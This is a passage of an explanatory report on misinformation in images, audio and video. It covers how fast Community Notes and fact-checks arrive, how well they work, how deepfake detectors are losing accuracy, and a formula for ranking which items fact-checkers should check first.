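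In a study by Drolsbach and colleagues of X posts with Community Notes, health made up 3.80% of the AI-generated misleading posts. The problem could be larger than this share suggests, because most of the known deepfake doctors appeared on Facebook and TikTok, which the study did not cover.

In *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* (Pelley, 2026), doctors in Canada said that the advertisements were costing patients money and endangering their health. That patients lost money shows that some viewers believed the videos and acted on them. But none of these reports identifies a patient who became ill as a result, and no such case seems to have been published elsewhere.

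This kind of harm would be hard to notice. Suppose 300,000 people see a fake video like Shaw's and one in 10,000 stops taking metformin. Those 30 people would be scattered among many clinics, and their blood sugar would rise over several months. Their doctors would record poorly controlled diabetes and might never ask about Facebook. Clinics could find such cases by asking patients why they stopped a medicine, and could keep a copy of any video they mention.

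### True stories that discouraged vaccination

The most careful attempt to combine exposure with its effect concerns COVID-19 vaccines, and its main finding is about stories that were mostly accurate. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Americans who used Facebook in early 2021. For each link, they multiplied the number of views by the expected change in vaccination intentions from one view:

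total impact = Σ (views of the link × effect per view)

The researchers took view counts from Facebook's data. To estimate the stories' effects, they ran experiments with a total of 18,725 people, who saw vaccine stories and said how likely they were to get vaccinated. Because testing every link this way would have been impractical, the researchers looked for features of a story that predicted its effect, collected ratings from the public, and used machine learning to extend the predictions to the remaining links. The best predictor was how strongly a story implied that vaccines endanger health, according to VaccineNation.

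A made-up example shows why the multiplication matters:

| Story | Views | Change in intention per view | Total impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged falsehood | 1 million | −1.5 points | −1.5 million |
| Unflagged, accurate but alarming | 50 million | −0.3 points | −15 million |

The falsehood is five times as persuasive, but the accurate story does ten times as much damage because 50 times as many people see it.

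Falsehoods flagged by fact-checkers lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged content did, but few people saw them. One *Chicago Tribune* story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, reached more than 50 million Facebook users. That was over six times the views of all the flagged content combined, CIDRAP reports. The doctor did die, and officials were investigating, but many readers probably took the headline to mean that the vaccine had killed him.

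Allen and colleagues estimated that, in total, unflagged stories that encouraged skepticism about vaccines lowered vaccination intentions by about 2.3 percentage points per user, 46 times the 0.05-point effect of flagged falsehoods. An exploratory calculation suggested that as many as three million more Americans might have been vaccinated if not for the skeptical content.

The estimate of three million is much less certain than the comparison between the two kinds of story. It assumes that when people's stated intentions change, their behavior changes by a predictable amount. It also adds up effects measured in single sessions, although a fifth story about a death after vaccination may change a reader's mind less than the first.

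Flagged falsehoods may have reached few people partly because Facebook showed posts to fewer people once fact-checkers had rated them false. Without the flags, these falsehoods could have caused a larger share of the harm, so the finding doesn't show that Facebook could safely have stopped limiting them.

It also provides little evidence about video, because the researchers counted links. Their data left out private messages and any video or picture uploaded directly to Facebook. To apply the method to the Peshawar videos, researchers would need to know how many parents watched each one and how much a single viewing changed their willingness to vaccinate. There are rough figures for how many parents watched, but nobody measured the effect of watching.

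## Whether corrections arrive in time, and whether they work

A correction can limit a post's spread only while people are still sharing it. Whether the correction arrives in time depends on how quickly people repost the post and how quickly somebody checks it and shows readers the result.

### The life of a post and the wait for a note

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, timed the reposts of 237,180 English-language posts for which users had written Community Notes. On average, a post took about six hours to get half of the reposts it received in its first 36 hours. This is a better figure for misleading posts that attract notes than the 79.5 minutes the median tweet took to get half its views in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, because that sample consisted mostly of tweets that hardly anybody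 saw.

If a post has a half-life of h hours, the share of its reposts still to come after t hours is:

share still to come = 2^(−t/h)

The formula assumes that reposting decays exponentially, so that the post gets half of its remaining reposts in every period of h hours. The second clock comes from CONVEX, the dataset of notes about images and videos, for which Chrysidis and colleagues report the median time from a post to its first note. With a half-life of six hours, the formula gives:

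| Category | Hours to first note, images | Reposts still to come | Hours to first note, videos | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 9.4 | 34% | 9.1 | 35% |
| Edited | 8.5 | 38% | 9.8 | 32% |
| AI-generated | 11.7 | 26% | 11.3 | 27% |

Reposting may not decay as the formula assumes. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* found that views of some tweets followed a logarithmic curve, which rises steeply at first and then slowly. If reposts followed such a curve, with half of the 36-hour total arriving in the first six hours, 33% would remain for AI-generated videos and 39% for miscaptioned ones. With a half-life of 80 minutes instead of six hours, less than 1% would remain for either kind of video under the formula, and roughly 20% on the logarithmic curve.

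The percentages in the table are upper limits, because X shows a note only after raters agree that it is helpful. Chuai and colleagues found that the median note appeared 18.1 hours after its post, when, according to the formula, only 12% of reposts are still to come. Just 13.5% of helpful notes appeared within the first 5.75 hours.

CONVEX has no text posts, but *Better with Experience* (2026) gives separate delays for health posts with and without media. It covers 6,336 notes on which raters reached a verdict, either helpful or not helpful. The median times were:

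| Type of post | Hours from post to first note | Hours from note to verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Text and image | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Text and video | 6.1 | 6.4 |

Notes took about as long for images and videos as for text. These delays are probably shorter than usual, because notes that arrive early are more likely to collect enough ratings for a verdict. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which also studied health posts, found a median of 10.4 hours to the first note.

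Professional fact-checks are slower still. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check was published four days after the false story first appeared, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). By then, a post on X with a six-hour half-life would have received nearly all its reposts. In the Brazilian WhatsApp groups of 2018, a fact-check that took four days would have come after most of the spread of misleading images, but about half of the misleading texts would have kept circulating for another six days or more. Even a prompt fact-check has trouble reaching WhatsApp users, because the app has no equivalent of a Community Note that travels with a forwarded file.

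### Why agreement takes so long

X's scoring system estimates how helpful a note is after allowing for each rater's usual generosity and for agreement that political leanings would predict. A note needs a score of at least 0.40, among other conditions. The system also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero, as if each had about nine extra ratings of zero. Laprevotte writes the score of a note with k ratings as:

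score = r × k / (k + 8.97)

Here r is the note's average rating after the adjustments. A note with an r of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40, and one with an r of 0.5 needs 36. The need for enough ratings makes it harder for a few allies to get a note published, but it can also delay a good note or prevent it from appearing. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had met the system's other main conditions and found that about a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no more ratings from qualified raters after their first day. About 9% of all notes appear publicly.

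AI-generated videos take longer to get a first note, but raters are more likely to reach a verdict on at least one of their notes. In CONVEX, raters did so for 36.2% of posts with AI-generated video, compared with 29.5% of posts with miscaptioned video. The gap was smaller for images, at 30.5% for AI-generated and 28.4% for miscaptioned.

X does not show a note if the verdict is "not helpful". The share rated helpful was 81.4% for AI-generated videos and 71.1% for miscaptioned ones, presumably counting only notes with a verdict. Multiplying these by the shares that received a verdict suggests that X showed a note on roughly 29% of the AI-generated videos and 21% of the miscaptioned ones.

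Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI-generated media contain visible flaws that raters can confirm for themselves, and that notes often cite AI tools as evidence. Whether a video is synthetic is also a simpler question, usually with a yes-or-no answer, whereas raters may agree that a protest video is two years old but disagree about whether its caption is misleading. Alternatively, people may mostly write notes on obvious fakes. In that case, the high rate of agreement would be weak evidence about convincing fakes, which may never get a note.

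### Attempts to make notes faster

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write Community Notes, which human users still rate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes shown each day by 86%. The largest AI writer, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. On posts that also had a note from another writer, it was first 60% of the time.

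Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes and built the Community Writer, but the data and the system's code are public. CONVEX ends in January 2026, so the delays it records mostly predate these changes, and first notes probably arrive sooner now. But faster writing does not shorten the wait for ratings, and more notes could lengthen it because the same raters would have more to rate. To limit this, the Community Writer deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail.

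In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test on X, raters found 13.07% of an AI system's notes helpful, compared with 18.02% of human notes. The gap may be partly because the system submitted its notes later and they collected fewer ratings.

Laprevotte proposes saving time differently, by showing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already shown. On past data, the rule would have shown notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier. If a post's reposts have a six-hour half-life, a note shown that much earlier would be in place for about 11% more reposts.

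Replies often correct misleading posts on X long before the platform shows a Community Note. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that more than 99% of the misleading posts it studied had a reply disputing the claim before anyone wrote a note. But readers have to open the replies to see the correction, and then decide whether to believe someone they don't know.

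### What notes do to reposts

Reposts fall over time with or without a note, so a before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the note's effect. Chuai and colleagues matched posts that got a public note with similar posts that did not, and compared how much reposting fell in each group. Suppose a post drops from 100 reposts an hour to 20 after its note appears, while its match drops from 100 to 50. The reduction attributed to the note is then from 50 to 20, or 60%.

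By this method, notes reduced reposts by an average of 61.2% over the following hours. The effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth. Slaughter and colleagues compared each post with a weighted combination of others that had spread in a similar way, and estimated a reduction of about 46%.

The effect on a post's total reposts is much smaller because most reposts come before the note appears. Chuai and colleagues estimate that notes prevented 14.9% of reposts over 36 hours, close to the lifetime figure of 11.6% from Slaughter and colleagues. If every note had appeared two hours after the post, the reduction would have been 52.3%. The decay formula gives a similar result. With 79% of reposts still to come after two hours, reducing those by 61.2% prevents 49% of the total.

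The same arithmetic suggests that notes would prevent a similar share of reposts for AI-generated and miscaptioned videos. AI-generated videos get a public note more often but later. If notes appeared as soon as somebody wrote them and cut later reposts by 61.2%, they would prevent about 4.9% of reposts of AI-generated videos and 4.5% of reposts of miscaptioned ones, counting reposts of posts on which X never shows a note. Both figures would be lower once the wait for ratings is included.

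Most of the evidence suggests that notes work better on posts with media, but one paper contains a contradiction. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, reports a reduction of 64.4% for posts with media and 53.9% for those without. In the 2026 version, the results section describes the effect as smaller for posts with media, while the discussion section says media "significantly amplified" it. The results section is probably mistaken, since the earlier figures agree with the discussion and Slaughter and colleagues also found a larger effect on posts with media. Notes may work better on these posts because they can refute a picture concretely, for example by linking to the same photograph in a news story from years before.

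Since 2023, X has let note writers attach a note to an image or video itself, so the note can also appear on other posts with the same file. A new copy of an old fake can therefore carry a warning from the start, whereas a reworded text needs a new note.

Notes also make authors more likely to remove a post. Chuai and colleagues compared posts whose notes scored just above the threshold for display with those whose notes scored just below it, and estimated that a public note raised the odds of deletion by 94.3%. Notes do not appear to change authors' habits, however. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) followed 19,854 accounts and found that those with a public note posted about as much over the next four weeks as similar accounts without one.

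### How fact-checkers check each kind of media

**Miscaptioned media.** Fact-checkers usually start with a reverse image search, which looks for close matches to a picture on the web. For a video, they search for several still frames. A copy from before the supposed event proves the caption false, as with the "looted goods" video from Madrid that circulated after the French riots. Finding no earlier copy proves little, because the footage may come from a private chat or somebody may have cropped or mirrored it.

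The next step is geolocation, or working out where a recording was made. Checkers compare buildings, road layouts, signs and hills with satellite images and street-level photographs. Shadows and weather can help establish the time. Finding the location can take minutes for a famous square and days for an ordinary street.

To check edited media, fact-checkers look for the original and compare the two versions. The slowed clip of Nancy Pelosi was easy to expose because the full speech was public. When there is no public original, checkers have to rely on traces of the editing, such as shadows that point in different directions or a jump in the background noise.

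**AI-generated media.** A fully synthetic picture has no original to find. Checkers can test whether the scene is possible, as when the X user compared a building with satellite images of its stated location. They can also look for a provenance record, information about how a file was made. Some AI companies add an invisible watermark or a digitally signed label to their output, and such a watermark helped expose the fake picture of an elderly couple in Paris. A missing record proves nothing, because many tools add none and a screenshot removes a signed label. A valid record doesn't make a caption true either, because someone can post a genuine photograph with a valid record and lie about where it comes from.

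**Audio.** A voice note has no faces or landmarks to identify, and the common search engines can't search for a speech recording the way they search for an image. Somebody has to listen to the recording or transcribe it before checking its claims. If the supposed speaker is famous, an expert can compare the voice with genuine recordings, but messaging apps compress audio and remove some of the detail needed for this. If the speaker is an unnamed "nurse", the checker may be unable to tell whether the voice is real, but can still ask the hospital whether the claim is true.

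Looking closely is not a reliable substitute for these methods. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked out the deepfake from five videos, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

### Detectors are losing accuracy

Automatic detectors could save time if they were reliable. Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialized detectors and three general-purpose models that can interpret images. They used about 21,700 images from CONVEX, half of them AI-generated and half real but miscaptioned. The most accurate of the six, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, was right 69.9% of the time.

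The detectors became much worse at recognizing AI-generated images between early 2023 and late 2025. The figures for four of them were:

| Detector | AI images caught, early 2023 | AI images caught, late 2025 | Real images wrongly flagged, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (specialized) | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| BFree (specialized) | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
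| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

RINE's overall accuracy fell from 74.2% to 54.0%, barely better than a coin toss. Its false alarm rate stayed roughly constant, which means accuracy fell because RINE missed more of the newer fakes. The researchers did not retrain any of the detectors, so the results show how quickly a detector goes out of date rather than how well an updated one could do. Newer general-purpose models may also do better.

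Errors in CONVEX's labels probably make the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. About 8% to 9% of the labels for these two kinds of image disagreed with a hand check, so even a perfect detector would seem to make mistakes. Gemma 3 may have had an unfair advantage because it helped assign the labels, although it had seen the notes when it did so. The test did not cover video or audio.

These error rates matter because note writers cite AI systems as evidence. Among notes in CONVEX's image data that named a particular AI model or tool, 46.8% mentioned Grok, and some of those linked to its answer about the image. Suppose people asked Grok 4.1 Fast about 1,000 images, of which 160 were AI-generated. At the error rates in the test, it would correctly flag about 84 of them and wrongly flag about 178 real ones, so about two-thirds of the images it flagged would be real. That proportion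 would be lower if people asked only about suspicious images, but a detector's answer alone is still weak evidence for a note.

### Whether a warning undoes the damage

Even a warning shown before a fake video may not cancel the video's influence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments. In the first two, with 175 and 275 Americans, participants watched what looked like a secret recording of John Carter, an invented local official, admitting he had taken a bribe. A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession.

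Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and some saw a real version of the video with an actor. All of them then rated whether Carter was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with zero meaning "impossible to say". The averages in the second experiment were:

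| Warning | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General reminder | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific warning | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised belief in Carter's guilt by 2.43 points relative to the control group, which averaged −0.29. The specific warning reduced that increase by 1.52 points, or about 63%.

Disbelief in the warning may explain part of the result, but not all of it. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was fake. Those 52 gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, and more than half of them cited the video's content as a reason for thinking him guilty.

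The third experiment tested 223 people in the UK with a newer AI-generated video, in which an invented vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. The specific warning again reduced belief in the confession but didn't eliminate it. Half of the 30 people who saw the warning and accepted that the video was fake still relied on the video.

The main weakness of these experiments is their invented setting. Carter does not exist, so participants had no outside facts to consult and may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge, a possibility Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge. The experiments also had no group that read the confession as text, so they do not show that a false video is harder to correct than a false article.

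The general warning also lowered belief in the real confession, from 2.18 to 1.49, though it did not make people noticeably more likely to call the video a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against such general warnings.

Studies of political deepfakes give mixed results on whether corrections work. In an experiment in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), fact-checks did not fully repair the damage to the targets' reputations. In the first experiment in *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), with 443 people, homemade deepfakes about invented scandals created false memories, though not consistently more than text did. In a follow-up with 300 people, the researchers found no lasting measurable effect on beliefs or memories after they had explained the deception.

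An explanation from the researchers who made the fake is probably the strongest correction anyone could receive, because they have no reason to lie and the explanation reaches every participant. A Community Note lacks both advantages. Most reposts happen before the note appears, and many people who saw the post by then will never see the note.

### Corrections as text or video

If video makes a false claim more convincing, it might do the same for a correction, but there is little evidence for this. *Lessons learned*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that funny deepfake videos can reduce belief in misinformation. This suggests that video corrections can work, but not that they work better than the same facts in writing.

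A video correction also takes longer to make. If it appears three hours later than a written one would, a post with a six-hour half-life has only 71% as many reposts left to prevent. The video would then have to be about 41% more effective per viewer to prevent as many reposts as the written correction. Wittenberg and colleagues found that video had only a small advantage in changing opinions, so it is unlikely to make up the difference unless it also gets many more people to notice the correction. A fact-checker could avoid the delay by publishing a written correction first and adding a video later.

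## Whether fact-checkers should put non-text media first

The argument for checking images, audio and video before text has four premises:

1. Posts with media spread faster or further than text posts.
2. That spread causes serious harm.
3. A check can arrive in time and change what people do.
4. An hour spent checking media prevents more harm than an hour spent checking text.

The argument depends mostly on the last premise. If it is true, fact-checkers should check media first even if media spread no faster than text. Without it, the other three premises are not enough, because a text rumor can also spread widely and do harm, and a check of it can also arrive in time.

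### The case for and against each premise

The best evidence on spread is that misleading posts with images or video got more reposts on X, and false images got more shares in Brazilian WhatsApp groups. But reposts do not measure speed, and voice notes may have spread more slowly than text. Fact-checkers also have a practical reason to ignore these averages on X, where they can see how many views each post has. If a text post has 500,000 views and a video has 20,000, the higher average for videos is no longer a reason to check the video first.

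The averages could still help when there is no view count, as on WhatsApp, or when a post is only minutes old. Even then they are a weak guide, because repost counts vary much more between individual posts than between formats. Which format spreads most may also depend on the country. For *Misinformation as a Harm* (2023), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers from 15 countries. One in the United States thought short texts and images were the most likely to go viral, while some in India said video.

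On harm, the killing in Bidar shows that a clip with a false warning can lead to a death. But most fakes do nothing of the kind. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, examined 112 items that the British charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026, all of which involved AI or might have. They judged that 66 of them (59%) had little or no potential to cause a specific harm:

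| Reason | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The false impression was trivial | 17 | A fake picture of Nicolás Maduro in US custody, where he really was |
| Acting on the claim would do no harm | 19 | A sports car left intact by the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | A cruise ship dumping sewage, with 1.8 million views and mostly skeptical comments |
| Believers could not or would not act harmfully | 6 | A hurricane video that convinced mainly people outside the storm's path |

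Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential for harm.

These are judgments about what could happen, and three of the four researchers work for Full Fact. The other 46 items also include some worrying ones, such as a fake picture of masked men with axes at a Birmingham hospital. A few items like that could outweigh dozens of harmless ones, which would be a reason to check dangerous items first, whatever their format. The study has almost no text items, so it cannot show whether non-text media are more dangerous than text.

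Notes on X seem to work better on posts with images or video, which is a reason to put media first. But most reposts happen before a note appears, and Akhtar and colleagues estimate that a typical professional fact-check takes about a day of work. A late check can still be useful if the same file comes back months later, but written claims come back too. Full Fact (2025) has seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on health service waiting lists with the number of cases, and can now correct the error quickly.

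The premise about hours is hard to defend for non-text media as a whole, because they include some of the quickest items to check and some of the slowest. Many miscaptioned photographs take only minutes to expose, but audio is harder. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that Full Fact had the most trouble with audio-only items, because experts' tools were inconclusive and a skilled impersonator could have made the recording. Text varies as much, since one call to the police may settle a rumor about a suspect's name, while a claim about a secret meeting may be impossible to check.

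### A priority score

A fact-checker can compare individual items instead of formats:

priority = (views still to come × harm per view × share of that harm a check prevents) ÷ hours of work

Suppose an editor has three items waiting to be checked. Assume for now that each view does one unit of harm and that a check prevents all further harm. The ranking would be the same for any other values that were equal across the three items.

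| Item | Views still to come | Hours of work | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned video | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Suspected voice clone | 200,000 | 8 | 25,000 |
| Text rumor naming a suspect | 500,000 | 0.5 | 1,000,000 |

The video and the rumor rank equally because the rumor has half the audience but takes half the time to check. The voice clone ranks far lower, although it is the item most likely to make the news.

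The clone would tie for first if each view of it did 40 times as much harm as a view of the others. At 50 times, it would come first with 1,250,000. Such a gap is possible if, for example, the video shows a flood from the wrong year while the clone has a police chief telling residents that a named family has kidnapped a child. But the text rumor also names somebody. If that person is innocent, the rumor could be just as dangerous as the clone, in which case it should come first by a wide margin.

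A slow check takes more of the fact-checker's time and also prevents less harm, because people keep watching in the meantime. If views have a six-hour half-life, 94% are still to come after half an hour, 89% after one hour and 40% after eight. Using those figures as the share of harm prevented breaks the tie, since the rumor now scores about 944,000 and the video about 891,000. The clone falls to about 9,900 and would need to do about 95 times as much harm per view as the rumor to match it.

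The editor could raise the clone's score by limiting the check to whether the police chief's claim is true, which may take an hour. The fact-checker could publish that answer without determining whether the voice is real. In the first version of the example, this would raise the score from 25,000 to 200,000. Fact-checkers would still check an item with a low score, but later. Checking the video and the rumor first delays the clone by 90 minutes, while checking the clone first delays both of them by eight hours.

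The formula has no term for format, so format matters only if it changes one of the other terms, for example because a video attracts more viewers or frightens them more. Giving video a separate bonus would count that advantage twice.

### Where the score can go wrong

Checking a claim that few people have seen can do harm by drawing attention to it. Fact-checkers told Sehat and colleagues that they might hold off on such claims for this reason. If a check would cause more harm than it prevents, the share of harm prevented is below zero, and the editor should leave the item alone however quick it would be to check.

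A small audience can also include somebody powerful. A fake video of a British member of Parliament defecting to another party got only about 2,000 views, but it came up at Prime Minister's Questions. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues give a much more serious example, which was text. Few South Africans had heard of Peter Duesberg's false theory, published in an academic journal, that HIV does not cause AIDS. But President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy because of it, with disastrous results. For a claim like that, asking who is likely to act on it is more useful than estimating the average harm per view.

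Harm per view is the hardest term to estimate. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact checking what matters*, offers three questions that could help:

- Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantially false understanding of events?
- Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
- Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it?

The answers sort claims into those with and without the potential for harm, but they do not produce a number. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tried the model since 2024. Cunliffe-Jones says independent researchers still need to compare its predictions with what happens.

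Rough estimates of harm may be enough. In the example, an editor who could only sort claims into 1, 10 and 100 units of harm per view would still have ranked the clone last at 10 units and first at 100.

### What fact-checkers check now

Akhtar and colleagues examined 9,255 claims that fact-checkers had covered and found that 28.68% contained media or needed media to check them. Of all the claims, 20.07% involved images, 8.06% video and 0.55% audio. The share was much higher in a larger Google-led study, *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), in which 83 trained raters went through 135,838 English-language fact-checks. By their count, about 80% of recent claims involved media.

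Different definitions probably explain part of the gap. In AMMeBa, a claim counts as media-based if removing the picture or recording would make it incoherent or much less effective, or would take away its evidence. A written claim that a politician was drunk, posted with a slowed-down video, qualifies. The two projects also drew on different sets of fact-checks. Neither figure shows what share of all misinformation involves media, because fact-checkers choose what to check.

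Dufour and colleagues also found a shift toward video, which appeared in more than 60% of media-based claims by the end of the study. Fact-checkers did not slow their other checks as video checks increased, so Dufour and colleagues suggest that much of the extra capacity had been going into video. AI-generated images were rare until the spring of 2023, and false context was still the most common problem with images when the data ended that November. In the later period that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, AI was confirmed or suspected in 24% of Full Fact's checks, up from 8% a year earlier.

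If the AMMeBa figure is close to right, many fact-checkers already put media first, and the remaining question is how to use any extra time. Once a team has checked the day's most important videos, the most important one left may matter less than a text rumor the team has not checked.

A media-first rule would also prioritize many posts in which the media hardly matter. In the X data collected by Borenstein and colleagues, the second most common kind of image accompanied a false statement but played no part in the deception. Fact-checkers would have no reason to check such a post before the same statement without a picture, unless the picture had brought it more readers.

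Fact-checkers already weigh most of the terms in the score. Sehat and colleagues interviewed 23 fact-checkers, all of whom gave priority to claims that could cause physical harm. One described weighing how many people might act on a claim against how badly it would hurt each of them. The interviewees also tended to leave slow checks until they had finished easier ones. Most decided case by case rather than by a set method.

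Fact-checkers' incentives do not always match the score. Some platforms paid for each completed check, which rewarded quick work even on harmless claims. Editors also liked subjects already in the news, which brought readers to the site.

### Tiplines and repeated files

A WhatsApp tipline invites people to forward anything they doubt, which gives fact-checkers a rough substitute for view counts. In *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil*, Burgos describes one run by Comprova, a group of 24 Brazilian newsrooms, during the 2018 election. The tipline received 105,078 messages in 12 weeks. Software grouped similar images, recordings and videos, so the team could see which ones kept arriving.

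No format dominated among the most-sent items. The tipline received a fake screenshot of a conversation 663 times and a text about election fraud 541 times. It also received one false story in two formats, 217 times as text and 445 times as a video with the same script. The story claimed that the candidate Fernando Haddad and his running mate would stage an attack on themselves, using actors in Bolsonaro T-shirts.

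That comparison holds the claim constant, which few studies do, but it covers only one story. People may also have been more likely to ask about the video because they were less sure what to make of it. Tipline requests measure what people want checked, which is related to, but not the same as, how far it has spread.

Checking is more efficient when people submit the same file repeatedly. Comprova received 30 voice notes and other recordings a total of 1,642 times, so checking each one once could have answered about 55 requests on average. A computer can recognize a file it has seen before by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. An exact hash changes when somebody crops or compresses the file, so fact-checkers need a less strict matching method to catch altered copies.

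Media is easier to match than text that people reword, but this advantage is smaller than it may seem. All 541 copies of the fraud text used the same words, so they could be matched too. Full Fact also has software that finds repeated claims in articles and broadcast transcripts without anyone forwarding a file. And matching a picture does not establish whether a post is true. A photograph that was once miscaptioned may come back with the correct caption, so somebody still has to read the words.

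Chatbots can send a stored verdict in seconds, but people have to trust it. Lim and Perrault (2024), in *Fact Checking Chatbot*, showed 527 residents of Singapore 16 headlines with verdicts from a simulated WhatsApp bot. Half the verdicts were deliberately wrong, to test whether people followed them blindly. Overall, the results supported using a chatbot, though people who said they trusted the government were less likely to follow verdicts that carried its name. The study tested written headlines, so it does not show how people would respond to a verdict on a voice note from a friend.

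### Fewer fact-checkers and new rules

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop paying fact-checkers in the United States and use notes written by users instead, as X does. Fact-checkers elsewhere worried that they would be next. According to Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025), nearly 160 projects were in Meta's program at the time, about a third of all active fact-checking projects worldwide. PolitiFact (2026) reports that many of the programs outside the United States were still running in June 2026.

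The number of fact-checking projects fell slightly, from 441 at the end of 2025 to 437 on June 1, 2026, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Duke Reporters' Lab 2026 census* (2026). Ten opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 organizations in 71 countries. According to the network's summary of the results, 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, although 62% had growing audiences.

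With fewer hours, fact-checkers leave more low-scoring items unchecked, though the ranking stays the same. The end of Meta's US program also makes each check less effective in the US, because a false rating used to limit how widely Facebook showed a post and the new user notes do not. American fact-checkers now have to reach readers in other ways, which may be easier with a false claim that returns every month than with a video that disappears in two days.

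New laws mainly target synthetic media. The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic output so that software can recognize it, and requires organizations that publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act set these duties to begin on August 2, 2026. It does not require disclosure from people who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes. India has required platforms to label AI-generated media since February 2026.

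Marks like these can turn an eight-hour check into a short one. Full Fact's staff increasingly rely on SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, and in 2026 OpenAI began adding watermarks that fact-checkers can detect. But visible glitches were still the most common evidence, found in 68 of the 112 items that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined. Neither law requires a label on a genuine video with a false caption, so neither addresses the largest category of misleading media.

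Takedown deadlines have become shorter too. In India, platforms now have three hours to remove unlawful material after an order from a court or the government, down from 36. A US law requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, whether real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request. The US rule spares fact-checkers from checking some of the most harmful deepfakes, because the victim does not need to prove that the image is fake. The Indian deadline is riskier for political material. Three hours is too short for most checks, so a platform may remove a genuine video because an official has called it false.

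### Real footage dismissed as fake

As people learn that anyone can fake a video, it becomes easier to deny a real one. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated. Many people at the event had filmed the same crowd. Fact-checkers who publish mostly about deepfakes could make such denials more believable.

People can also use fakes to discredit real events. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, an AI-generated image showed a man resembling Arsen Ostrovsky, who had been injured, smiling while a woman applied fake blood to his face. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that people responded with antisemitic abuse, threats and accusations that he had staged the attack.

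Experiments suggest that the danger is real but depends on how the denial or warning is made. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested what happens when politicians falsely dismiss reports of a scandal as misinformation. In several experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in total, the tactic won back support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. Those data predate today's video generators, so video may offer less protection now. General warnings can do damage too. In an experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky, a reminder about deepfakes also made people doubt a real video.

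Open denials that an image is authentic seem to be rare on X, at least in posts with images. Borenstein and colleagues had a category for such denials, which together with two other small categories contained fewer than 800 of about 27,000 posts. This probably understates the problem, because people can call a video fake in a reply without posting an image. The count also leaves out people who quietly stop believing what they see.

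No study seems to have tested whether giving deepfakes priority makes people dismiss real footage more often. Fact-checkers can still reduce that risk by naming the specific fake file instead of warning about video in general, and they could also confirm more genuine footage. According to *Fact-check? True!* (2026), only 8% of professional fact-checkers' verdicts in a collection of about 118,000 claims concerned true claims, although roughly half of the posts that users questioned were accurate. A clip that people wrongly call fake can score well on the formula, since confirming it quickly may prevent the same kind of harm as quickly correcting a fake.

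### When prevention is the better use of an hour

Some misinformation comes in too many pieces to check one by one. The 5,800 AI-generated protest videos that Maldita.es found on TikTok averaged about 15,000 views each. At an hour per video, checking them all would take one person about three years. Even if all those views were still to come, the average video would score only 15,000, compared with 1,000,000 for the miscaptioned video in the example.

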